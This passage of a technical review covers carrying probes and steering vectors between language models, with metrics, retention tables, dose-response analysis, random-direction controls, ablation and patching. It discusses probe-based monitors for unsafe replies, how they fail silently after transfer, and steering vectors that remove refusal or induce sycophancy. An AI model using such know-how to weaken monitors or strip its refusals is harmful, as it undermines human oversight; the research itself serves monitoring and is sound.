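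The measure d′ (d-prime) has no such ceiling. It is the distance between the two classes' mean scores, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the scores in both classes are normal with equal spread, the difference between a random positive score and a random negative one has mean d′ and standard deviation √2, in units of that spread. The chance that this difference is positive is the AUROC, so

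AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)  and  d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a d′ of 2.33 and an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.81, so the transferred probe keeps 78% of the separation. Under the same assumption one can work out what each probe would catch as an alarm.

| Measure | Native probe | Transferred probe | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
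| AUROC above chance | 0.45 | 0.40 | 89% |
| d′ | 2.33 | 1.81 | 78% |
| Positives caught with 10% false positives | 85% | 70% | 82% |
| Positives caught with 1% false positives | 50% | 30% | 61% |

All four rows describe the same two probes. An auditor who reads millions of conversations can't handle many false alarms, so the last row best shows how well the probes would work for them.

The ratio is also unreliable when the native probe barely beats chance, because the denominator is then close to zero and small errors produce huge ratios. Sadeghi and Becker leave the ratio undefined when the native AUROC is below 0.6, but some of their ratios just above that cut-off still exceed 2.

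### Reading and steering across LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma

Sadeghi and Becker provide the most useful comparison of probes and steering vectors so far because they put both through the same transfers. They used three instruction-tuned models from different families, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, for truthfulness and 2,000 Yelp reviews for sentiment. They took each activation from the last token of the text, at a layer about 44% of the way through the model.

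They first tested 14 directions within each model, both as probes and as steering vectors. The directions differed in λ, the strength of the regularisation in their probe formula. As λ grows, the correction for within-class variation fades and the direction approaches the plain difference of means.

Probing worked best when λ was near the average within-class variance per dimension, with AUROCs of 0.96–0.98. Steering worked best with directions closer to the difference of means, in all three models and for both concepts. For truthfulness, the direction with λ set to that average variance, near the best probe, had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means at the same level of side effects. In Gemma, the difference of means for truthfulness is almost useless as a probe (AUROC 0.596), yet adding it still moves the model towards true answers.

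A direction that works well for a probe can work poorly for steering, partly because a good probe subtracts noise. Suppose one coordinate holds the concept plus some noise and another holds the same noise alone. The best probe takes the first minus the second, so its direction has a large component along a coordinate that contains nothing about the concept. When the direction is added to the model's activations, that component is useless or does damage.

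They fitted maps between every pair of models on 12,800 Wikipedia texts without concept labels, then used the maps to carry over probes and steering vectors, each by its own rule. They compared each carried probe with the target model's best probe, and each carried difference of means with the target's own. The steering effect is the change in the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one, or for positive over negative words. They measured every effect at a fixed side effect on neutral sentences, a KL divergence between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats depending on the model and concept. The table gives the retention ratios.

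| Source → target | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| LLaMA → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → LLaMA | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → LLaMA | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

The probes keep 81–91% of the native probe's AUROC above chance, and the steering vectors keep 44–93% of the native effect. Steering retention is lower than probe retention in 11 of the 12 cases, and the exception is sentiment from LLaMA to Qwen.

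Sadeghi and Becker set their rules for classifying cases before running the experiment. A ratio of at least 80% counted as strong sharing and one below 50% as weak. Nine cases are inconclusive, mostly because steering retention falls between the two cut-offs. One case, truthfulness from LLaMA to Gemma, counts as shared for probing only, and two sentiment cases count as shared for both probing and steering. Sadeghi and Becker therefore call the result a descriptive tendency. The cut-offs are round numbers, so the ratios are more informative than the categories.

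The ceiling accounts for part of the gap. On the d′ scale the probes keep only 65–79%, and steering retention is lower than probe retention in 9 of the 12 cases instead of 11. Those nine are all six truthfulness cases and three of the six sentiment cases. Even on this scale, one ratio measures separation between classes and the other measures a shift in preference. They have no common unit, so a ten-point difference between them is not meaningful.

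Better evidence comes from a third concept, "unknown". The model answers a factual question six times, and the probe has to predict whether none of the answers will be correct. The native AUROCs are 0.92–0.94, further from the ceiling. Across all six pairs, carried probes keep 82–92% of the native d′, while carried steering vectors reach 30–79% of the native effect on how often the model abstains from questions it would otherwise answer wrongly and inconsistently. The concept is somewhat confounded with abstention, though, because the model had already abstained on 68–92% of the questions it never answered correctly.

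Sadeghi and Becker caution that part of the steering loss may come from poor maps, which account for 48–70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13–47% on the concept texts. Their figures give this explanation little support for truthfulness, where the two maps into Gemma fit the concept texts best (25% and 26%) yet have the lowest steering retention. However, a map's overall fit, like FVU, depends mostly on the directions that vary most, so it is a weak measure of how well the map carries one particular direction.

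The twelve cases are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all come from three models and a peculiarity of Gemma would affect eight of them. Most of the cross-model work uses one layer per model, and the texts for probing differ from the prompts for steering. Within each model, the best probe and the best steering direction still differed when the texts and prompts were matched, but nobody repeated the transfers with matched texts. The probe comparison also uses the λ that works best in the target model, and finding it requires labels from that model. This probably matters little, since the best λ is nearly the same in all three models.

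Using the wrong rule to carry a direction into a new model does far more damage than any of this. Probes carried into Gemma with the steering rule keep between −10% and 17% of the native AUROC above chance. When Gemma's difference-of-means vector is carried into LLaMA and Qwen with the probe rule, it remains a poor probe and has almost no steering effect, but with the steering rule it has 62–81% of the effect of those models' own vectors.

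### Probes on distances to shared examples

A probe can also transfer between models without a learned map. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) run each model once on a fixed list of 300 or 600 example texts, called anchors, and store the activations. The probe's input for a new text is the list of angles between its activation and each anchor's. This list of angles has the same length and order in every model, whatever the width of the activations. To avoid choosing a layer, they join the activations of all layers into one vector before computing the angles.

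Each probe was trained on one model, then frozen and applied to others. The figures below are averages over several target models. For each target, the source probe chosen was the one that did best on the remaining source models, so the choice required no labels from the target.

| Task | What the probe predicts | Native AUROC | Transferred AUROC | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two options | which answer is correct | 0.891 | 0.731 | 59% |
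| MMLU (exam questions), two options | which answer is correct | 0.962 | 0.962 | 100% |
| BeaverTails | whether the reply is unsafe | 0.949 | 0.864 | 81% |
| Toxic-chat | whether the reply is unsafe | 0.875 | 0.836 | 90% |
| MATH-500 | whether a half-written solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88% |

Bakker and Louizos report 90.7% retention for predicting correct answers, averaged over six sets of questions. Four sets are near 100%, but the two versions of TruthfulQA are at 59% and 79%, so the average doesn't show the poor transfer on those two. They also found larger losses when they measured how many positives each probe catches at a 10% false positive rate, as expected from the ceiling.

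Here too, retention depends on the choice of native probe. The table's native probes use angles to anchors as input. On MATH-500, an ordinary probe on the target's own activations scores only 0.779, and using it as the baseline raises the transferred probe's retention from 88% to 100%.

Anchors do more than make the input lengths match. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same activation width and number of layers, so an ordinary probe trained on one can be applied unchanged to the other, but it performs at chance. Probes on anchors transfer well between the same two models. Transfer also works well across model sizes. A probe from a 1-billion-parameter Llama scores 0.948 on the 70-billion version, where a native probe scores 0.960.

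Some transferred probes fail severely. On a task where the probe predicts whether a solution to a mathematics problem will be correct, transferred probes score about 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, which is near chance, while a probe trained on that model scores about 0.785. GPT-OSS evidently contains the information, but the old decision rule doesn't extract it. Similarly, on the two-option TruthfulQA questions, every probe transferred to Llama-3.2-3B was near chance, while the probe trained on that model performed well. Nothing in the source models' results would have predicted either failure. However, Bakker and Louizos found that transfer tends to be worse into models that answer the questions badly, so poor answers give an auditor some reason to suspect a transferred probe.

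### Why a readable direction can be idle

Probe accuracy measures what can be read from the target's activations, but a model can contain information that its later layers ignore. For example, an activation might have two coordinates that both average +1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent. The first has a standard deviation of 1 around those averages and the second has a standard deviation of 0.1, but the later layers use only the first.

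A covariance-adjusted probe weights each coordinate by its difference in means divided by its variance, which here gives 2/1 = 2 for the first coordinate and 2/0.01 = 200 for the second. The probe therefore depends almost entirely on the second coordinate, and it is nearly perfect. But the model's output depends on the first coordinate, so deleting the second changes nothing in the output, and a push of one unit along the probe's direction moves the first by only 0.01. Suppose a second model stores the concept in the same way, but its later layers read the second coordinate. The probe has the same AUROC in both models, but its direction substantially affects the output only in the second model.

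An idle copy like this can arise because an earlier layer already used the concept and left it in the residual stream, because the model uses the concept at another token, or because the direction encodes something that only correlates with the concept in the test texts. Sadeghi and Becker's layer-by-layer results look like the first case. In LLaMA, truthfulness is about as readable near the end of the network as in the middle, but adding the difference of means shifts the preference for true answers by 0.31 nats at layer 14 and by only 0.03 at layer 28, even though they allowed almost five times as large a side effect at layer 28. None of the directions they tried at layer 28 had much effect, though an untested one might.

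Researchers who probed language models for grammar ran into this problem before anyone built monitors from probes. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, which train the same kind of probe on labels assigned to words at random. If the probe does nearly as well on these labels, its accuracy reflects its own capacity to memorise. A control task can expose a probe that is too powerful, but a probe can pass it and still detect a property that the model doesn't use. Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced soon afterwards, tests directly whether the model uses a property. It removes the property from the activations until a linear probe can no longer find it, then measures how much the model's predictions change. They found that how well a probe could detect a property was a poor guide to how much the predictions depended on it.

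Different directions can also have similar effects on a model's output. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) derives three directions for refusing to answer in Qwen3-1.7B, from a probe, a dictionary latent and direct optimisation. They are 50–81 degrees apart, yet pushing the activations along any of them turns most wrong answers into the opening words of a refusal. Only about a third of these openings continue as real refusals, the same share that Kazei got by forcing the opening words without changing the activations. A probe carried over to the target model could therefore steer it successfully while pointing in a very different direction from a probe trained on the target itself.

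### Correctness probes across fourteen models

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, combined probe transfer with a removal test. They ran 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They trained a linear probe on each model's activations to predict whether the model would answer correctly, then applied the probe to another model's activations to predict that model's successes.

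The transferred probes were right 66% of the time. Always guessing each model's more common outcome gives 62.9%, so the probes gained about 3 of the 37 points available, though they beat that guess in 78 of 91 model pairs. The shuffled-label baseline of 55% makes the result look better than it is. In describing their method, Usama and Chang don't mention a map between models of different widths, so it is unclear how they transferred the probes.

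It is also unclear what the probes detect. The models' success rates differ between kinds of problem, so a probe that detected only that a question was hard, or that it came from the mathematics set, could gain a few points in any model. Kazei checked for this within single models by comparing each probe with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, length and subject. On Kazei's own question set, the correctness probe for Qwen3-1.7B beat the best of these classifiers by 2.4 points, which is within the noise. On two other question sets, the margin for the Llama 3.2 3B probe was 21–25 points, so activations can add a lot. Without such a comparison, a gain of 3 points after transfer doesn't show that two models share a representation of their own correctness.

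For the removal test, Usama and Chang took the directions with the most weight in each probe and projected them out of the activations. This changed only 1.5% of answers. They conclude that the models share information about correctness without using it to produce answers.

The sample can't support that conclusion. This version of the test used only the five problems that all 14 models had solved. If every model answered all five, there were 70 answers, and 1.5% is a single changed answer. A binomial interval around one in 70 reaches up to about 8%. Answers are also likely to be hardest to change on problems that every model solves.

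In a relaxed version, they ran eight models on 60–100 problems each, using problems that at least ten models had solved. Overall, 5.5% of answers changed, ranging from 3% to 7% across models. Several hundred answers are enough to rule out a large average effect from removing these particular directions, but only a handful changed for each model, too few to rank the models.

The test has two other gaps that more problems wouldn't fix. Usama and Chang give no figure for removing random directions, so some or all of the 5.5% may be what any small disturbance would cause. They also don't report whether a newly trained probe could still detect correctness after the removal. If it could, the model may have used another copy of that information, and the low rate would show that the removed directions were replaceable, not that correctness was irrelevant.

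The outcome they measured also fits the concept poorly. A model might represent that it is likely to be right and use this to decide how firmly to word its answer, or whether to answer at all. Removing the representation would then change its hedging but not which option it chooses. A test of whether the model uses the representation has to measure something the concept could plausibly control.

### When detection is enough

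A monitor that flags unsafe replies doesn't require this causal evidence. It only has to score unsafe replies higher than safe ones, and it can do that equally well whether or not the later layers use the direction. Bakker and Louizos's results on unsafe replies are therefore the right kind of evidence that a monitor works, as are AUROCs from any other transferred probe, provided that the tests use the target model's own activations and texts like those the monitor will face.

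Accuracy has to be measured as the share of positives that the monitor catches at the threshold its operators will use, with a false-positive rate they can tolerate. If the old threshold fails on the new model but a new one works, the direction has transferred but the calibration has not, and an auditor should report the two separately.

Some labels from the target model are still necessary, because transfer can fail without visible signs, as it did on GPT-OSS. The number needed depends mostly on the positive examples. If a monitor catches 80% of 50 positives, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or nearly 6 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 70% or 90%. Positives can be hard to find in a well-behaved model. In the three models from other families that Bakker and Louizos used as a further test, only 1.0–4.8% of the BeaverTails replies were unsafe, or between two and ten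 replies in a test set of 200 prompts. On one of these models, the transferred probe's AUROC was 0.575 with a standard error of 0.126, so the monitor could be useless or fairly good.

Probe accuracy alone can't support a claim about the model's own reasoning. A probe that separates true statements from false ones can be used to flag false statements, but claiming that the model recognises a statement as false and makes it anyway requires evidence that the probed direction helps produce the answer. Deleting the direction to remove a behaviour requires the same evidence. A direction the model doesn't use may also be a weaker basis for a monitor that has to keep working after updates, since further training creates no pressure to preserve something the model's predictions don't depend on. None of these studies tested that, so it is safer to repeat the accuracy check after every update.

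## Steering strength in the new model

A steering vector works only if the target model's later layers respond to it, whereas a monitor can rely on a direction that the model doesn't use. To test a steering vector, researchers run the target model with the vector added at several strengths, including zero. At each strength, they record how strongly the model shows the target behaviour and how much the vector damages its other behaviour.

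*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) gives a detailed example of such a test, though only for native vectors. Raj computed difference-of-means vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each vector was added at nine strengths from −2 to 2. The behaviour score is the probability the model gives to whichever of two answers fits the behaviour. The damage score is the change in accuracy on three standard tests of academic knowledge, school science and common sense.

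Raj then picked the strength with the largest effect whose accuracy loss stayed within a fixed limit, and tested that setting unchanged on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings still had a reliable effect and stayed within the limit. The share was 72.7% with a limit of three points and 76.8% with five. The effects on behaviour held up well on the new questions (a rank correlation of 0.945), so the failures probably came mostly from accuracy losses that were larger there than on the questions used to choose the strength.

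### Potency and efficacy

Pharmacologists describe a drug with two separate numbers, and both are useful for steering vectors. Potency is how small a dose works, usually given as the dose that produces half of the largest effect. Efficacy is how large the effect can get at any dose. A common formula for the dose-response curve contains both:

effect(a) = E aʰ / (aʰ + mʰ)

Here a is the strength, E is the largest possible effect, m is the strength that gives half of E, and h sets how steeply the curve rises.

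Suppose a vector in the source model has E = 80 percentage points and m = 5, with h = 2. In target A the carried vector has the same E but m = 10. In target B it has the same m but E = 50. The effects in percentage points are then:

| Strength | Source | Target A | Target B | A / source | B / source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 16 | 5 | 10 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 64 | 40 | 40 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
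| 20 | 75 | 64 | 47 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 40 | 79 | 75 | 49 | 0.96 | 0.63 |

Both targets keep 63% of the effect at strength 10, so testing only that strength would miss the difference between them. In target A the vector lost potency, and doubling the strength makes up for it. In target B it lost efficacy, and no strength brings the effect above 50 points.

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) found this ambiguity in real curves. The experiments compare two settings of the same model, not two models. Researchers usually choose a steering strength in single-turn chat, while developers often run the model as an agent that calls tools over many turns. Earlier work summarised the change with a gain ratio, the steering effect in the agent setting divided by the effect in chat. Pinto swept the strength in both settings and compared the half-maximal doses.

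For a vector that makes Qwen2.5-7B refuse, the half-maximal dose fell from 33.0 in chat to 20.6 in the agent setting, so the vector became more potent. For Llama-3.1-8B the dose rose from 4.8 to 5.9, so the vector became less potent. At one tested dose in each model, the gain ratio was close to 1 (1.04 for Qwen and 1.00 for Llama), and a measurement at that dose alone would have missed both shifts. Over the whole sweep, Qwen's ratio fell from 10.05 to 0.84 and Llama's rose from 0.07 to 1.11. In all five cases that Pinto scored, the ratio was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others.

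Llama is the only model in which potency clearly fell, but under a stricter rule for including doses, its confidence interval reaches slightly below zero. An automated research system ran the experiments, and Pinto lists several errors in the record of the controls. The main point, that one ratio can't determine two unknowns, follows from the algebra and doesn't depend on these cases.

The curve also stops being meaningful at high doses because the model's text becomes incoherent. When Pinto steered OLMo-2-7B towards refusal while the model was acting as an agent, the vector had nearly its full effect at dose 30, but only 23% of the replies were still coherent. At dose 43, only two of 200 replies were coherent, and the measured effect was zero. A curve fitted to all the doses put the half-maximal dose 20 units higher than in chat, even though the effect first crossed one half at a dose 3.6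 units lower than in chat. Pinto excluded this case, but anyone who reports only a fitted number would have no reason to exclude it.

### Why the strength can't be copied

A raw steering strength doesn't carry over between models, so Raj divides it by the typical length of the activation to make doses comparable. In Pinto's data, the half-maximal doses in chat range from 4.8 in Llama-3.1-8B to 2,320 in Gemma-3-12B, a factor of 479. Dividing by activation length reduces the factor to 21.7, or to 2.7 without Gemma. A researcher who had tested only the other models would therefore have trusted the correction and given Gemma a badly wrong dose.

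The correction fails because length measures how big the push is, not how strongly the later layers respond to it. The better approach is to sweep the strength in the target and compare the vectors at the same side effect. For small doses, one can show why this is fair. Let g be the gradient of the behaviour score with respect to the activation, and let H describe how sensitive the model's predictions on neutral text are to small changes in the activation. Then

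effect ≈ a (g·v)

KL ≈ ½ a² (vᵀHv)

The effect grows in proportion to the dose, while the side effect grows with its square. Fixing the side effect at KL = κ gives

effect ≈ √(2κ) (g·v) / √(vᵀHv)

Doubling the length of v doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the vector's scale cancels. Dividing the carried vector's effect by the native vector's also cancels the budget κ.

Suppose that at strength 1 the native vector shifts the behaviour score by 1.0 with a KL of 0.01, and the carried vector shifts it by 0.5 with a KL of 0.0025. At the same strength, the carried vector keeps 50% of the native vector's effect. At strength 2, the carried vector also shifts the score by 1.0 with a KL of 0.01, so at the same side effect, as measured by KL, it keeps 100%.

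These formulas hold only while the changes are small. Sadeghi and Becker compared their vectors at KL values below 0.003 nats, where the formulas should be roughly right, but making a model answer in French takes a much larger change. The carried vector may match the native one at a small KL budget and do worse at a large one. Reporting the ratio at several budgets would show this.

The choice of side-effect measure also matters. Using school mathematics problems and prediction of Wikipedia text, Raj found that settings that passed all three protected tests could still harm other capabilities. KL can miss such harm too, since it won't detect that a model has become worse at long calculations if the neutral sentences contain none.

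### Steering vectors carried between models

Few published transfers between models report full curves at matched side effects, so it is hard to tell whether most results are due to potency or efficacy.

Chen and colleagues transferred language vectors between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They computed each vector from 100 pairs of translated sentences from the European Parliament's proceedings, tested it on 163 prompts that did not ask for any particular language, and scored it by the share of replies in the intended language. Averaged over languages, the transferred vectors clearly steered the models, but the ratios of their scores to the native vectors' scores clustered near 0 and near 1. Vectors for more common languages transferred better. Vectors for general formatting instructions transferred less well than the language vectors.

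A ratio near 0 could mean that the map sent the vector in the wrong direction, or that the strength was too low. Chen and colleagues took the strength from real text in each language, which is sensible but shows the effect at only one strength per language. They also clipped the ratios between 0 and 1, so a carried vector that beat the native one would appear only to match it. The score measures only the language of a reply, so it would miss a drop in quality.

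Bello and colleagues did test a range of strengths, using the same pair of model sizes. They used 128 harmless and 128 harmful requests to compute a vector for removing refusal, and had GPT-4.1 judge whether the replies to harmful requests were harmless. They report that the carried vector had the same effect as the native one, whichever of the two models it came from. But each point on their curves averages only 15 replies, so its standard error can reach 13 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two points can reach 18. A carried vector that lost a quarter of the effect could easily look the same as the native one.

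Their second test covers many more behaviours but is less informative than it seems. For each multiple-choice question, they measured the gap between the logits of the two answers in Gemma-2-9B, once with the native vector and once with the carried one. The two sets of gaps correlate strongly across questions. However, both come from the same model answering the same questions, so at strength zero they are identical and the correlation is already 1. Two vectors that did almost nothing would also give a correlation close to 1, and a mean squared error, the test's other measure, close to zero. Subtracting the unsteered gap from each steered gap before computing the correlation would fix this.

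Bello and colleagues also describe a concurrent study by Oozeer and colleagues (2025), who got mixed or negative results with affine maps and mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder instead. Oozeer and colleagues trained their map on the same data they used to derive the steering vectors. A map trained this way may fit the concept better, but its success is weaker evidence that the two models already represented the concept similarly.

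#### Win rates over twenty pairs

The broadest comparison is Agarwal's *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models* (2026), whose results Pinto summarises. Agarwal transferred concept directions between all 20 ordered pairs of five models and tested nine steering strengths. The win rate is the share of cases in which steering has an effect at the best positive strength for that pair. Translated vectors had a win rate of 71.0%, compared with 68.0% for native vectors and 65.7% for a baseline. The advantage of the translated vectors was not statistically significant (p = 0.14, with the five models as the units).

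The native vectors beat the baseline by only 2.3 points, so there was hardly any native effect to retain. These results therefore don't show that translated vectors are as good as native ones. With the baseline as the floor, the retention ratio would be 5.3/2.3, or 230%, which is meaningless.

Choosing the best strength for each pair also raises win rates. A vector with no real effect and an even chance of winning at any one strength would win 50% of the time with one usable strength, but 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴) with four independent ones. Neighbouring strengths give similar results, so the real inflation would be smaller. Still, Agarwal counts between one and four usable strengths, depending on the model and method. The method that won 71.0% at its best strength had an average effect of −0.004 at a fixed strength. Pinto notes that the published data can't show how much of this gap comes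 from selection.

*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) avoids this selection by giving each carried vector the strength that worked best for the target's native vector. This removes the advantage of extra tuning but penalises a carried vector that is merely less potent. Using the native strength tests whether the carried vector can replace the native one directly, while a full sweep tests whether it could do so after recalibration.

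#### Fit of the map and size of the effect

In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) tested whether a better map produces stronger steering in 20 pairs of a teacher and a student model. They mapped the teacher's activation on a question into the student and blended it with the student's own activation or substituted it, rather than adding a steering vector. On TruthfulQA questions that the teacher had answered correctly and the student had not, this corrected 14.0–50.0% of the student's answers, depending on the pair. On school mathematics problems it corrected 8.5–43.3%.

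The correlation between the share of variance the map explained and the correction rate was about −0.07. The best steering strength depended on the student. Phi-3-Mini was the easiest to correct on TruthfulQA and the hardest on mathematics.

The correction rates are probably too high because each is the best result from 128 combinations of layers and strengths. The questions include only those the student got wrong, so the rates don't measure how many right answers the intervention would have spoiled. The lack of correlation is more useful, although noise in the correction rates would weaken any real relationship. It agrees with Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness results, where the best-fitting maps led to the worst steering.

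### How much depends on the recipient

If the student or target largely determines the effect, a strong effect after transfer may be little evidence about the vector. The clearest evidence for this comes from within single models. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. They built vectors to make the models mention the hint in their written reasoning, then tested each vector on other hints and other question sets.

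In Gemma-3 12B, steering with matched vectors raised the rate of mentioning the professor by 26 percentage points on one question set, 10 on another and 6 on a third. When vectors were swapped between hints or question sets, the effect depended mainly on the hint or set used to test the vector and hardly at all on the one used to build it. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors built on two of the question sets had no positive effect on those sets but worked on the third. On the easiest set for Gemma, four ways of building the vector gave effects of 24 to 28 points. Across hints, the size of the steering effect was unrelated to how well a probe could detect whether the model mentioned the hint.

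Steering worked reliably in only one of the three models, and each test set had only 129–165 questions, so small differences between vectors could have gone unnoticed. Studies that move vectors between languages within a model have had similar results. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026), Bengali vectors worked well in other languages even where steering Bengali text itself had little effect. In *PRISM* (2026), which steers tool-calling models towards or away from violations, the vectors from different languages were most alike in Ministral, with an average cosine of 0.90, but steering also had the smallest effects there. Using a vector from another language did not weaken steering in Qwen, but it roughly halved the effect of steering towards violations in Llama.

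None of these experiments moved a vector between models, and nobody has yet repeated the hint experiment with a mapped vector. If the pattern holds for mapped vectors, their raw effect will mostly reflect how easy the target model is to steer. The retention ratio corrects for this as long as the native vector is tested on the same prompts. If the native vector has no effect on a behaviour, a transfer test on that behaviour can't show whether the transfer worked.

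### Random directions as a control

Steering hard enough in any direction can turn refusals into outputs that a judge no longer counts as refusals, so researchers compare a steering vector with directions unrelated to the concept. Raj uses three kinds of unrelated directions.

A norm-matched control is a random direction with the same length as the steering vector. This is the weakest of the three controls, because a random direction in 3,584 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/√3584, or 0.017, with any particular direction the model uses. Most of it lies along directions in which activations hardly vary. A steering vector can beat this control just by pointing in a direction the model uses, even if that direction is unrelated to the concept.

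Label-shuffled controls address this. One takes the same texts, assigns the labels "with the concept" and "without it" at random, and computes the difference of means again. If the activations have covariance Σ and the two groups have n₁ and n₂ texts, the shuffled difference has an average of zero and a covariance of approximately

(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) Σ

A difference-of-means vector computed from shuffled concept labels tends to point along the directions in which the activations vary most, as many real difference-of-means vectors do. If the real vector steers no better than this control, the concept labels contributed nothing.

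A KL-matched control best fits a comparison at matched side effects. It is a control direction scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text as much as the steering vector does, so any remaining difference in the target behaviour comes from the two vectors' directions.

Raj's steering vectors did substantially better than all three kinds. The margin is much narrower in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), where vectors for the language of the task gave an average accuracy of 65.87%, compared with 63.59% for the vector of the nearest other language, 62.43% for random vectors and 62.10% for the vector of the most distant language. The nearest language's vector did about one point better than the random vectors. Without that comparison, its result might have been taken as evidence that steering transfers between languages.

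Several random directions give a better baseline than one, and their average effect is fairer to use than the strongest. Pinto draws at least five per case and notes that the strongest of five is a biased estimate of a random direction's effect.

A regression map best reproduces the directions along which both models vary strongly, so almost any vector sent through it could end up pointing in a direction that is easy to steer the target along. A transfer therefore needs another shuffled control. One can shuffle the labels in the source model, send the resulting vector through the same map, and test it in the target at a strength that causes the same side effect as the transferred concept vector. If the shuffled vector steers nearly as well, the effect comes from the map and the target, not from the source model's representation of the concept.

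### What a working vector shows

If a carried vector beats these controls when side effects are matched, it can change the behaviour in the target model. This doesn't show that the target model normally uses that direction to produce the behaviour.

Suppose the target model's logit for refusing is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is large on harmful requests and small on harmless ones, and x₂ is zero on all ordinary text. Adding (0, 1) to the activation raises the logit exactly as much as adding (1, 0), but the model's refusals on ordinary text depend entirely on x₁. If the source model used x₁ and the map sent its vector to x₂, the retention ratio could be 100% even though the vector acts on a component that has no effect on the target's refusals on ordinary text.

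The steering strength a vector needs can give a partial warning that it hasn't transferred. Researchers can measure the distance along the carried vector between the target model's activations on texts with and without the concept, then express the strength as a multiple of that distance. A vector that works at a multiple near 1 moves the activation about as far as the concept itself does. A vector that needs a multiple of 20 pushes the model into states that ordinary text doesn't produce. In the example above, the distance along x₂ is zero, so the multiple is undefined. Even a multiple near 1 doesn't show whether the later layers read the concept there or at another token. Researchers can test that only by removing the direction from unsteered activations or swapping its value between texts.

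## Removing and swapping features to compare causal effects

Tests that remove a feature or swap its value start from what the model computes on ordinary text, so they can show whether the model was using the feature. They work with both native and carried tools, so one can run them in the source and target models and compare the results.

### Ablation

Ablation removes a feature from the residual stream while the model runs. For a dictionary latent with activation z and decoder direction d, that means subtracting its contribution, as in the definition of causal similarity. If F is a score computed from the output, such as the log-probability of the correct answer, then

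effect = F(x − z d) − F(x)

A probe or steering direction v of unit length has no activation of its own. There one replaces the component along v with its average m over ordinary text:

x′ = x − (v·x − m) v

If the score falls sharply, the model needs the feature for that answer.

When removing a dictionary latent, one must also decide whether to keep the reconstruction error. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, compare two runs that both use the dictionary's reconstruction, one with the latent and one without it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, subtract the same vector, z d, from the original activation, which leaves the error in place. Keeping the error is safer, especially after a transfer, because a transferred dictionary reconstructs badly and the first method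 would measure the latent's effect in an already damaged model.

Removing any features does some harm, so the drop in accuracy should be compared with the drop from removing similar features. Hoang and colleagues chose nine latents in Gemma-2-2B that were active on nearly all prompts of a simple labelling task. On prompts the model had answered correctly, removing all nine cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other latents with similar firing rates and strengths left accuracy at 93.6% on average over 20 draws. In a second experiment, with a different dictionary design and a copying task, accuracy was 95.7% after removing the selected latents and 98.3% after removing the matched ones. Both differences are statistically significant, but the model relied heavily on the selected latents only in the first experiment.

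### Patching

Ablating a feature can have a large effect even if the feature carries no information about the text. For example, if a direction has the value 10 on every input and the later layers depend on that value, removing the direction ruins the output.

Patching tests for content by taking the value from a second text. If x is the activation on the text under test and x* the activation on the donor text, then

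x′ = x + (v·x* − v·x) v

Patching the constant direction has no effect because the two values are equal. Patching a direction that carries content should change the output to match the donor prompt. If a direction encodes which country a city is in, patching its value from a prompt about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris should make the model place Paris in Japan. The patch should not change the model's answers about the language of Paris, so a good test includes questions that the patch should not affect.

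A common variant starts from a prompt in which the needed information is missing. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, gave models lists of opposites such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?", then broke the pattern by changing the first word of each example pair. They applied the patch to attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Into the broken prompt they inserted a head's average output from intact prompts, and they measured how much the probability of the right answer rose:

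effect = p(answer | broken prompt, head output replaced) − p(answer | broken prompt)

Most heads had an effect near zero, and a few had a clear one.

### Path-specific ablation

Ablation and patching at one point in the residual stream affect everything downstream at once. They can't show, for example, which step of a refusal a vector controls. Because every later component reads the same running sum, one can give a single component the altered vector and let all the others read the original. For an attention head h,

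effect on h = Aₕ(x − z d) − Aₕ(x)

where Aₕ is some measurement of what the head does, such as how much attention it pays to a given token.

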